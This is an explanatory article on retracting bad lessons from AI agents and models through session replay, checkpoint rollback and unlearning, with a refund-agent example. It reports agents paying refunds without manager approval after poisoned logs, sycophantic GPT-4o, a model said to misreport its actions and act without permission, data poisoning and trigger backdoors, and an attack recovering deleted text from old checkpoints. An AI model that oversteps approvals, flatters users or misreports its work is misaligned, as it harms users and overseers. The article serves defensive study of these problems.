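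Another assumption is that the twin would have received the same later observations, apart from the bad item. A recorded tool result is valid only if the replayed agent makes the same call. Suppose the agent paid a $300 refund at step 97, but in the replay it asks a manager for approval instead. The transcript contains no answer because the agent never asked originally. A customer who wrote "thanks for the quick refund" at step 105 would also have written something else. Replay can't supply these replies, so the operator should stop at the first one and continue with a real person.

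The remaining assumption is that the agent did nothing irreversible outside the session after step τ. The operator has to deal separately with any refunds already paid, and should tell the agent about them when the replay ends. Otherwise the agent might pay the same customer again.

### Leakage and cost in the tests

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on 280 episodes from three sets of agent tasks. In LongMemEval, the item to forget was a personal fact from the agent's memory. In ToolSandbox, it was an identifier a tool had returned. The AgentDojo tasks covered office messages, banking and travel. In each episode, the agent learned the item, used it in its work and was then asked to forget it. The main results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

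Leakage is the share of episodes in which the item appeared in the agent's answer, its tool calls or what it saved to memory. Action distance measures how much the agent's tool calls differed from those of the clean reference, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Method | LongMemEval leakage | ToolSandbox leakage | AgentDojo leakage | Action distance | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
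| Delete the memory record | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 55 |
| Delete the source text | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 200 |
| Blank out the item's wording everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 220 |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Rerun the whole session without the item | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1,235 |
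| Rerun it, reusing the cache for the unchanged beginning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 133 |

The forget instruction's score of zero on AgentDojo is misleading because the follow-up task didn't need the item. Blanking out the wording stopped the leaks, but the agent's actions were no closer to the reference than with no intervention. Only selective replay and the full reruns reduced both the leaks and the differences from the reference actions to zero.

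The researchers also tried leaving the session unchanged and blocking tool calls that contained the forgotten identifiers. The agent still revealed the item in ordinary text in 92% to 100% of episodes. Blocking can therefore prevent a particular harmful action while the operator prepares a replay, but it doesn't clean the session.

Selective replay recomputed 133 tokens, about a ninth of the 1,235 recomputed in a full rerun. Most of that saving comes from reusing the clean beginning of the context, which ordinary caching also does. A rerun with caching recomputed 202 tokens, so selective replay saved only about a third by comparison.

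That remaining third depends on knowing which later steps the bad item didn't influence. In these episodes, half of the later work was independent of the item, and the researchers knew which half. Selective replay could therefore copy those replies instead of generating them again, which is much faster because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. When all the later work was independent, selective replay took about 3 seconds instead of 12. When none of it was, selective replay took as long as the cached rerun. An operator usually won't know which steps the item influenced, so they should plan to regenerate every later step.

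The zero leakage and the savings over a full rerun also held for Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters. Larger models may follow an instruction to forget more reliably, so the leakage rates for the weaker methods may not apply to them. The step count doesn't depend on the model's size. The test sessions were short, at little more than 1,200 tokens, while a support agent's session can run to many thousands. In a longer session the token savings could be much larger, but replay would be more likely to reach a point where a person would have said something different.

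### Replaying the refund session

The operator doesn't need special software for a basic replay. They can send the model service the transcript up to the end of step 89, followed by the ticket without the inserted statement, and let the agent continue from there. If the service still has the unchanged beginning in its cache, it reuses it. Otherwise the model reads those 89 steps again, which takes less computation than redoing them.

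The memory store has to be clean before the replay starts. If the false record is still there, the agent could retrieve it at step 91 and the replay would fail. The operator should also use the day 26 model, because the later weights contain the false rule.

If the program compacted the context after step 90, replacing older turns with a summary, that summary is suspect, and so is any encrypted state the model service produced after that step. The operator then needs the original transcript. If nobody kept it, the practical choice is to start a new session with the company's refund policy and the facts of the open tickets, taken from the ticket system rather than the agent's notes.

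## Rolling weights back to a checkpoint and replaying the training

Replay can also remove a bad lesson from a model's weights. The operator repeats part of the training instead of part of a session:

1. Find the first training step that used a bad example.
2. Load the last checkpoint from before that step.
3. Remove the bad examples from the training store, the files from which the training program reads its data.
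4. Repeat the remaining training steps without them.

In the refund case, the first of the twelve bad logs entered the training data on day 27. The operator therefore loads the model from the end of day 26, removes the twelve logs and repeats the fine-tuning for days 27 to 30. Days 29 and 30 had no bad logs, but the operator repeats them because their training built on the affected weights.

The other logs from day 28 onwards need to be checked again. By then the agent was running on a model that had been trained on bad logs, so all its work from that point belongs to the affected set. A log about a delivery date is probably fine, but the model could learn a milder version of the lesson from a log in which the agent decided whether to contact a manager, even if the agent never used the refund skill.

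### Rollback without replay

An operator can also load the old checkpoint without replaying the training. This is quick, but the model loses everything it learned after the checkpoint, including the good lessons. It suits an emergency, and the operator can still replay the training later.

OpenAI used plain rollback in April 2025 to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. This reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday the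 company began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its pre-release evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

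This case resembles that of the agent that learned to offer refunds because refunds brought good ratings. The users' ratings were genuine, so OpenAI could not have fixed the model by deleting a few false examples and replaying the rest. It would have had to change how much the ratings counted and retrain. The rollback also removed the update's improvements, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, included better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics.

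OpenAI rolled back another model, a version of o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In September 2026 the company found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release and cancelled it, so there was nothing to roll back. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

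### What the training program has to record

Replay needs more than the old weights. Most training programs don't simply subtract the gradient at each step. They use an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the current gradient, and AdamW changes the weight roughly in proportion to m/√v. The averages m and v are the main part of the optimizer state. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a bad example's contribution to m halves about every 7 steps, and its contribution to v about every 700. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, because if the operator restored the day 26 weights but kept the day 30 averages, the bad logs would still influence the first steps of the replay.

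Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a training program that records the other information. The program processes examples in small groups called microbatches and adds up the gradients from several groups before changing the weights. For each group, it logs:

| Logged item | Use during replay |
|---|---|
| IDs of the examples, in order | Puts the same examples into the same groups |
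| Random seed | Reproduces any random choices made in training |
| Learning rate | Sets the size of the step, which usually varies during training |
| Number of the update | Assigns the gradients to the right update |
| End marker | Shows when to stop adding up gradients and change the weights |

For the largest model tested, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.04% of an 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint, and for the smaller models the figure was at most 0.2%. The checkpoints account for almost all the storage. By comparison, amnesiac unlearning, described in *Revisiting the Past* (2025), saves the change to every weight at each step that the operator might later want to reverse.

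The operator has to start recording the exact order of the training data and the random seeds before training begins, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

Even a complete checkpoint may not load correctly. *Plumbline* (2026) examines 61 problems in the software that trains language models. In five of them, training resumed from a state that differed from the saved one, with an error in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data, the optimizer's step count or a table of weights. In all five, training continued without an error message. Before replaying the training without the bad examples, an operator can test for such faults by replaying it with all the original examples. If the result doesn't match the existing model, either the log or the loading procedure is at fault. Abdullah X ran this test on every model before trusting a deletion.

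### Several meanings of "retrain without the data"

Suppose that a microbatch has four examples and one of them is bad. The training program could handle the gap in any of these ways:

- **Placeholder:** put a dummy example in the gap and give it zero weight, so that every other example stays where it was.
- **Smaller group:** process the three remaining examples on their own.
- **Repacking:** move later examples forward to fill the gap, which changes the make-up of every later group.

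All of them train on the same clean examples but produce different weights. Repacking changes which examples contribute to each update and may change the number of updates. Even the smaller group can alter the result slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the rounding can vary with group size.

Abdullah X measured how far the results diverged for Pythia 160M, a model with 160 million parameters. The distances in the table are from the placeholder result. Each is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

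| Bad examples | Share of training replayed | Distance with smaller groups | Distance with repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 near the start | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 near the middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 near the end | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Removing 20 examples near the start of training made as much difference as removing 1,013 at random. The distance between the models seems to depend more on how long the runs had been diverging than on how many examples were removed. It doesn't indicate which model is better.

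Smaller choices also affect the result. If every example in an update is bad, the program can skip the update or run it with a gradient of zero. With a zero gradient, AdamW would still change the weights, because m, its running average of past gradients, is not yet zero. If the program averages the loss over a group, removing one example gives the others more influence. Abdullah X's program adds up the losses instead, so the other contributions stay the same.

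These choices affect what "exact" means. Besides the definition based on matching probability distributions, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) gives a stricter one that requires the same weights as retraining. Applying the stricter definition requires first specifying which version of retraining the weights must match.

Any of the three methods is acceptable for retracting a bad lesson, since none of them trains on the bad examples. Placeholders have the practical advantage of keeping the log valid and the rest of the training plan the same. With placeholders and deterministic computation, any difference between the old model and the new one comes from the removed examples.

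### Exact replay on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters

Abdullah X tested replay on Pythia 160M, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, during a further round of training after their original training had finished. For each deletion, two runs started from the same checkpoint. One used the original training store and gave the bad examples zero weight, and the other used a new store without those examples.

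The two runs ended with identical weights and optimizer states in every test. On Pythia 2.8B, the deletion removed 1,013 of 20,256 examples at random, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched bit for bit. As with replaying a session, the runs should match if they receive the same inputs, and the tests confirmed that the logs and the reduced store supply those inputs. But the two runs shared most of their code, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake in that code.

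Every run used a single GPU, with fixed software and settings that force deterministic calculation. Companies train large models on many GPUs, which may add up their partial results in a different order each time. Rounding then changes the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it adds from left to right, but as 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. Abdullah X has not shown that exact replay works across several GPUs.

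A replay with slightly different rounding still trains on no bad examples and produces a model that clean training could have produced, so an operator can do without an exact replay. But the operator then loses a simple way to prove that the replay went as planned, because the final files no longer match those of a second run.

### Why the forgetting test was inconclusive

Abdullah X also ran a standard test of forgetting on the Llama models, and the deletion appeared to have had almost no effect. The test uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The replay left out 400 of these question-answer pairs. For those 400, the correct answers had an average probability of 16.8% under the original model and 16.7% under the replayed model.

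On another measure, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the distributions of the two models' scores across the 400 questions differed by 0.015. Both distributions were about 0.21 away from that of a published reference model that had never trained on those questions, so the replay had brought the model no closer to it.

The most likely explanation is that the original model had learned very little about the authors, so removing the examples couldn't change its answers much. On the questions it was supposed to retain, it assigned a probability of only 16.5% to the correct answers, compared with 88.0% for the reference model. It was also trained at a very low learning rate, at most one ten-millionth.

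The test is inconclusive because Abdullah X didn't measure what the model knew before it was trained on TOFU. The reference model also came from a different training run, so its scores could differ for reasons unrelated to the 400 questions. A useful test would need a model that had clearly learned the facts and a comparison model trained the same way without them.

Exact replay also removes only the influence of the examples on the operator's list. If the operator in the refund case finds eleven of the twelve bad logs, the replay will still train the model on the twelfth.

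### How much training the replay repeats

Exact replay was slow in these tests. On Pythia 2.8B, replaying without the random 5% of examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training, which took 3,183. One of the removed examples appeared in update 2 of 1,266, so the replay had to start from the beginning. Leaving out 5% of the data didn't save 5% of the time, because the program processes the placeholders for removed examples like any other example.

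Randomly scattered examples nearly always cause this problem. Suppose that the training goes through T examples once, and m of them are bad and in random positions. The m bad examples divide the T − m clean ones into m + 1 stretches: one before the first bad example, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Some stretches may be empty. No stretch is likelier to be long than any other, so each has an average length of

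(T − m) / (m + 1)

The first bad example comes right after the first stretch. Its average position K is therefore

E[K] = (T − m) / (m + 1) + 1 = (T + 1) / (m + 1)

With a checkpoint immediately before that position, the operator has to replay T − K + 1 of the T examples. The average share is

(T + 1)m / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m / (m + 1)

| Bad examples at random positions | Average share of training to replay |
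|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The last clean checkpoint is usually saved some time before the first bad example, so the share of training that must be replayed is higher in practice. Repeated passes through the data raise it further, because every bad example already appears in the first pass. With m bad examples and E passes, the clean stretch before the first bad example averages about 1/(E(m + 1)) of the run. A single bad example in a five-pass run therefore means replaying 90% of the training on average.

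The refund case requires much less replay because the bad logs arrived late and close together. Returning to the end of day 26 means replaying 4 of 30 days, or about 13% of the training if each day has the same amount of data. If the same twelve logs had been scattered at random over the 30 days, the replay would cover 12/13 of the training on average, or nearly 28 days.

How much training a rollback saves depends on the kind of bad item. A planted rule often has a clear starting date, and all the training before that date is safe to reuse. Examples of a common mistake, or records about a long-standing customer, may go back to the first day of training, leaving no earlier training to reuse.

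An operator can reduce the work by using SISA from the start. This method, which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* covers, divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so removing one example requires retraining only the model for its shard. The saving shrinks quickly here too as bad examples increase. Twenty placed at random would affect almost nine of ten equal shards on average. The operator also has to run all ten models and combine their answers.

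### Going back far enough

Companies that train large models routinely use rollback, mainly to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. The team usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases they went back to an earlier one. The longest rollback undid 4,217 training steps.

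The loss kept spiking near step 200,520. The training program returned to the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and the spikes came back each time. Training got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000, presumably because the checkpoint at step 200,500 already contained whatever was causing the spikes.

Removing the data that seems to cause a problem doesn't always fix it. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the team that trained Google's PaLM dealt with about 20 loss spikes by going back roughly 100 steps and skipping the data that had triggered them. But in the experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the data only delayed the next spike, even when the researchers also restored an earlier optimizer state. They suspect that the instability was already in the weights and optimizer state, and that the skipped data had only exposed it.

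The first visible symptom is therefore an unreliable way to choose a checkpoint. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a faulty machine that repeatedly altered the gradients during training, yet its training loss looked identical to a healthy machine's. A false refund rule may be just as hard to see in the loss, since twelve logs are a small part of a month's data.

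An operator who noticed the unapproved refunds on day 30 and rolled back to day 29 would restore a model that already contained the rule. The operator can find the correct rollback date in the provenance graph. If the agent still skips approvals after the replay, the operator should look for bad logs that the trace missed and consider an earlier checkpoint.

### Old checkpoints can expose deleted data

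Rollback depends on keeping old checkpoints, which is a risk when the bad item is private information. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a full dataset, then fine-tuned new ones from the same starting point without the text to be deleted. They showed that someone with access to both the old and new models could recover more of the deleted text than someone with only the old model could.

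Their attack starts with the beginning of a deleted passage and predicts the rest, one token at a time. For each possible next token, it computes

score = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the token. The setting w controls how strongly the attack favours tokens that became less likely after the deletion. The attack ignores tokens that the old model considered very unlikely and picks the one with the highest score.

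For example, suppose a deleted medical record says a patient has diabetes. The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 45% and "diabetes" 40%, so its most likely answer is asthma. The new model still gives "asthma" 45% but gives "diabetes" only 10%. With w = 2, the score is the logarithm of p_old²/p_new. Because the probability of "diabetes" dropped, that ratio is 1.6 for diabetes and only 0.45 for asthma, so the attack correctly picks diabetes.

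Wu and colleagues counted how often an attacker who knew the start of a passage could reproduce the rest exactly:

| Deleted data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

For Llama 2, most of the exposure came from the old model alone, and adding the new one made a smaller difference. The old model is therefore a risk even if nobody compares it with its replacement. The new model alone was safe or nearly safe.

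The researchers tested defences against an attacker who has both models. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as they had deleted reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding random noise to the training weakened the attack, but enough noise to weaken it substantially also destroyed most of what the model had learned from the remaining data. The attack requires the models' weights or their token probabilities, so a company that keeps its models private and shows users only text is less exposed. A company that publishes its weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

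In the refund case, the false rule isn't secret, so the operator can keep the old models for comparison until they have checked the new one. If the twelve logs contained private information, the operator should delete the checkpoints from days 27 to 30. Those from day 26 and earlier are safe to keep because they were saved before the model trained on the logs. The training log still lists the IDs of the deleted examples, so it should use coded IDs instead of customers' names.

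The replay should save its own checkpoints for days 27 to 30. Otherwise, if the operator discovers another bad log from day 29, the only clean starting point will still be the end of day 26.

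## Unlearning a bad lesson from the current weights

Replay requires an old checkpoint, a training log and the time to repeat part of the training. Unlearning starts from the current weights instead, and changes them until the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the forget set. Most methods do this with a short extra round of fine-tuning, which searches for the weights θ that minimise

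L_forget(θ) + λL_retain(θ)

The forget loss goes down as the model loses what the bad examples taught it. The retain loss goes up if the model gets worse on examples it should still handle well, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. In the refund case, the forget set is the twelve bad logs, and the retain set could be a sample of clean logs from the same month. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

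### Three common forget losses

Gradient ascent is ordinary fine-tuning in reverse. It calculates the usual loss L on the bad examples, then moves the weights in the direction that raises it:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

Raising the loss on the bad text makes that text less probable, but the method has no built-in stopping point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so it can grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program keeps changing the weights after the lesson is gone, which damages other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

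Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. For each token of a bad example, its forget loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p_old)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives to the token, p_old is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. At the start p equals p_old, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push drops to 18% of that strength once p is a tenth of its old value, and to 2% once p is a hundredth.

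Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal computations instead of its output probabilities. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a vector h. On the bad examples, RMU minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c is a number that sets the length. This pulls the vectors towards an arbitrary point, so the later layers can't make much use of them. The retain loss keeps the vectors for other text close to where they were.

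*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to forget the answers to 100 questions about little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, and keep its other knowledge of the same topics. An answer counted as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of several wordings of the question. Another model compared the Llama model's replies to general requests before and after unlearning, so a win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

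| Method | Answers it should have forgotten | Answers it should have kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.0% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 2.0% | 46.8% | 22% |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 27% |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 37% |

Gradient ascent on its own made the model unusable. Adding a retain loss preserved most of the related knowledge, but the model often repeated a single word over and over, which explains much of its low win rate. RMU did the least harm but also removed the least of the targeted knowledge.

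### Subtracting the change that the bad examples made

*Revisiting the Past* describes Model State Arithmetic, which uses an old checkpoint without replaying the training:

1. Load a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model met the bad examples.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set alone, which gives the weights θ₁.
3. Calculate the forget vector, v = θ₁ − θ₀. This estimates how the bad examples change a model.
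4. Subtract a multiple of it from the current weights:

θ_new = θ_now − αv

The setting α controls how much to subtract. If the operator has a retain set, they can also fine-tune the checkpoint on a sample of good examples as large as the forget set and add a multiple of the resulting weight change.

In a toy model with only two weights, the checkpoint is (1.0, 2.0). Good training alone would have moved it to (1.6, 2.1), but because of the bad examples the current model is at (1.7, 1.6). Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the bad examples gives (1.2, 1.6), so the forget vector is (0.2, −0.4). Subtracting it once from the current model gives (1.5, 2.0), which reduces the distance from (1.6, 2.1) from 0.51 to 0.14. The distance doesn't reach zero because the bad examples affected the checkpoint slightly differently than they affected the real model later in its training.

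The researchers tested the method on OLMo-2-7B, an open model that had been trained on TOFU's questions about 200 invented authors and now had to forget 20 of those authors. They trained a clean reference model without those 20. Another model judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the reference model's answer or a wrong one. A task vector is a forget vector calculated from the current model instead of an old checkpoint.

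| Method | True answer gone | Same answer as the clean reference | Knowledge of other authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Model State Arithmetic | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Task vector | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Clean reference | 99% | 99% | 100% |

RMU looks best in two of the three columns, but it rarely gave the same answer as the clean reference because it often refused to answer. A refusal can reveal that somebody deleted something. Model State Arithmetic came closer to the clean reference but still gave a different answer more than half the time. The task vector's poor result supports using an old checkpoint. The researchers suggest that once a model knows the bad examples, training on them again gives a muddled estimate of their effect.

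The checkpoint can come from well before the bad examples. On TOFU, one from hundreds of billions of training tokens earlier worked about as well as one from just before them, but with one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, the model kept only 64% of its knowledge of the other authors. So an operator who saves weekly checkpoints could probably still use the method.

Unlearning can also remove too much. One test measured how well someone could tell deleted books from books the model had not been trained on, judging by how predictable the text was to the model. A score of 1 means the deleted books were always more predictable, and 0.5 means there was no difference. The clean reference scored 0.45, NPO 1.00 and Model State Arithmetic 0.37. With an older checkpoint, the score fell to 0.04, so the deleted books were far less predictable than the other books, which identifies them almost as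 clearly as a score of 0.96 would.

### Restoring what the model knew before

Retracting a false belief means restoring the earlier knowledge as well as removing the belief. A support agent that no longer believes the $500 rule should go back to asking a manager, not refuse to discuss refunds or make up a $300 rule. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning brings back the earlier knowledge.

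They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and replaced many of them with plausible false ones, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person and zero to five true facts about unrelated subjects. Training Llama-3 8B on these passages lowered its accuracy on the original facts from 65.8% to between 44.5% and 61.5%. Passages that included unrelated true facts lowered accuracy more than passages with only false facts. The unlearning methods received the passages but no correct answers.

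NPO brought accuracy back to between 62.8% and 64.9% in every version of the test. Gradient ascent lowered it further each time, and a third method, KL, rarely helped. KL trains the model to make its predictions on the forget set as different as possible from those it made before unlearning. For the version with four unrelated facts per passage, the first three columns cover questions that the model answered correctly before the false training and wrongly after it:

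| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | Still the false answer | Undamaged facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |

All three methods removed most of the false answers, so a test that measured only forgetting would have shown little difference between them. Gradient ascent mostly moved probability from the false answer to other wrong ones. NPO moved it back to the correct answer, which means the false training had suppressed the correct facts without erasing them from the weights.

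Restoration worked best for facts the model had known well, such as people's citizenship and languages. It mostly failed for causes of death and awards. It also failed when the damage was less specific. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that all kinds of statements about a "John" became statements about Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

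The contents of the forget set mattered too. When the researchers removed the unrelated facts from the passages before unlearning, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.7% with KL and from 35.3% to 47.5% with gradient ascent, but fell slightly with NPO, from 63.4% to 60.5%. An operator who uses KL or gradient ascent on the refund logs should therefore include only the steps that skip approval, not the greetings and delivery details.

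These tests were easier than a real case in one respect. The false training and the unlearning both changed only an adapter of the same design, and the model learned nothing useful in between, so an operator could remove the false training by detaching the adapter.

*Revisiting the Past* repeated the test on newer models, and NPO did much worse. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the false passages had lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 44.3%, NPO raised it only to 48.5%. Model State Arithmetic raised it to 64.0%, recovering 96% of the loss. On OLMo-2-7B, Model State Arithmetic recovered 84% of the loss, while NPO made the model slightly worse. The later tests used instruction-tuned or different models and another version of the NPO software, which may explain the gap. An operator therefore cannot rely on NPO to repeat its success in the original test. Model State Arithmetic has the better record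 on false facts, but it requires an old checkpoint.

### Why unlearning often leaves poison behind

The effects of poisoned training data are harder to unlearn than ordinary mistakes. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under very favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacks poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

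No method removed every kind of poison. One attack lowered the classifier's accuracy, to 69.6% with 1,250 poisoned images. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining without the poison. But continued training typically failed against attacks that made the classifier mislabel one particular picture. Gradient ascent helped against those attacks, but in the first test it reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing. It did not give a similar improvement on GPT-2, where the attack made the model respond to a trigger word.

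In another test, the researchers poisoned some training images with harmless random noise and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they measured whether the classifier's gradients on the clean versions of those images still correlated with the noise. Perfect unlearning would leave no correlation. A common privacy test suggested that most of the methods had worked, but the noise test found traces of the deleted images after all of them.

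Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of clean ones, so a short round of unlearning can't fully undo the change. The poison also moves the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse it. An effective method therefore has to use the poisoned examples. Gradient ascent and Model State Arithmetic both do, but the published tests of Model State Arithmetic cover false facts, invented authors and books, and don't include hidden triggers.

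### When the operator has found only part of the poison

Operators rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples, and a retrained model can learn the same trigger again from those they miss. Removing a fifth of the poison was enough in one Δ-Influence test, but Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, found partial removal unreliable. They trained image classifiers on data in which up to 2% of the pictures had a small white patch and a false label. They then varied how many of these pictures they identified for removal, from one to all of them. On average, retraining without the identified pictures corrected only 40.7% of the errors that the patch caused.

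Their method builds on selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which does no further training and so can't relearn the trigger from the remaining poison. SSD estimates how important each weight w is for the known poison (I_bad) and for the training data as a whole (I_all). If I_bad is more than a set multiple of I_all, SSD shrinks the weight:

w ← w × min(k·I_all/I_bad, 1)

With k = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important for the poison as for other data shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Undiscovered poison makes up a tiny part of the dataset, so it hardly raises I_all and does little to stop the trigger's weights from shrinking.

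Potion changes the importance estimate so that a few extreme values don't lead it to shrink useful weights. It also chooses how strongly to unlearn without knowing how much poison exists. It makes the unlearning stronger until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known poisoned examples, then goes a little further to allow for those not yet found. It corrected 93.7% of the errors on average, compared with 83.4% for plain SSD, and reduced the loss of normal accuracy from SSD's 5.7% to 1.4%.

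Unlike replay, an unlearning method such as Potion might weaken the rule even if the operator in the refund case misses one bad log, because all twelve logs teach the same thing. But Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a refund rule can be worded in many ways, while a white patch is identical in every poisoned picture.

### Suppression and the meaning of "unlearning"

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it, and further fine-tuning can bring it back, which researchers call relearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. The two parts had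 little in common, so learning one should not have taught the model the other, yet accuracy returned to 54.6%.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore some of what a model has unlearned. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the model that had unlearned through gradient ascent with a retain loss reproduced 2% of the answers before such fine-tuning and 51% afterward.

Many methods only suppress a lesson, and some researchers object to calling these methods unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for methods that come close to the clean reference for a precisely defined forget set. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal. They point out that some popular benchmarks never compare the model with a retrained one, so a method can score well just by making the model refuse.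 In one of their examples, a model that learned mathematics from unauthorised solutions may later refuse every question in that dataset and still have the skill it learned from them.

The support agent's bad lesson is also more a habit than a fact, so an operator who reads that a method "unlearns" should check whether the researchers compared its results with those of a retrained model. Suppression may still be acceptable as a temporary measure if nobody will fine-tune the model again.

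### Why similar sentences bring the lesson back

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that whether fine-tuning restores an unlearned fact depends more on the sentence structure of the new data than on its subject. Researchers used to think the subject mattered most, and an earlier benchmark supported that view. But the benchmark's sets of related data were larger, so models trained on them also received more updates. When the number of updates was equal, meaningless filler text restored a model's knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

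In the main experiment, a model unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors, including their full names. The researchers then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other covered the full names of different authors, with questions in the same form as the deleted ones. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the deleted names, while the questions in the same form restored some after only a few updates.

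Every deleted answer began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning lowered the probability of that phrase more than that of the names, so when the model saw the phrase again with other authors, it started producing the phrase again and completing it with the old names.

The remedy is to reword the forget set before unlearning. GPT-4o paraphrased the deleted questions in many forms, so the model could no longer lower its loss just by avoiding one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning with these paraphrases, none of the names came back. The model also forgot faster, which did less damage to the rest of its knowledge.

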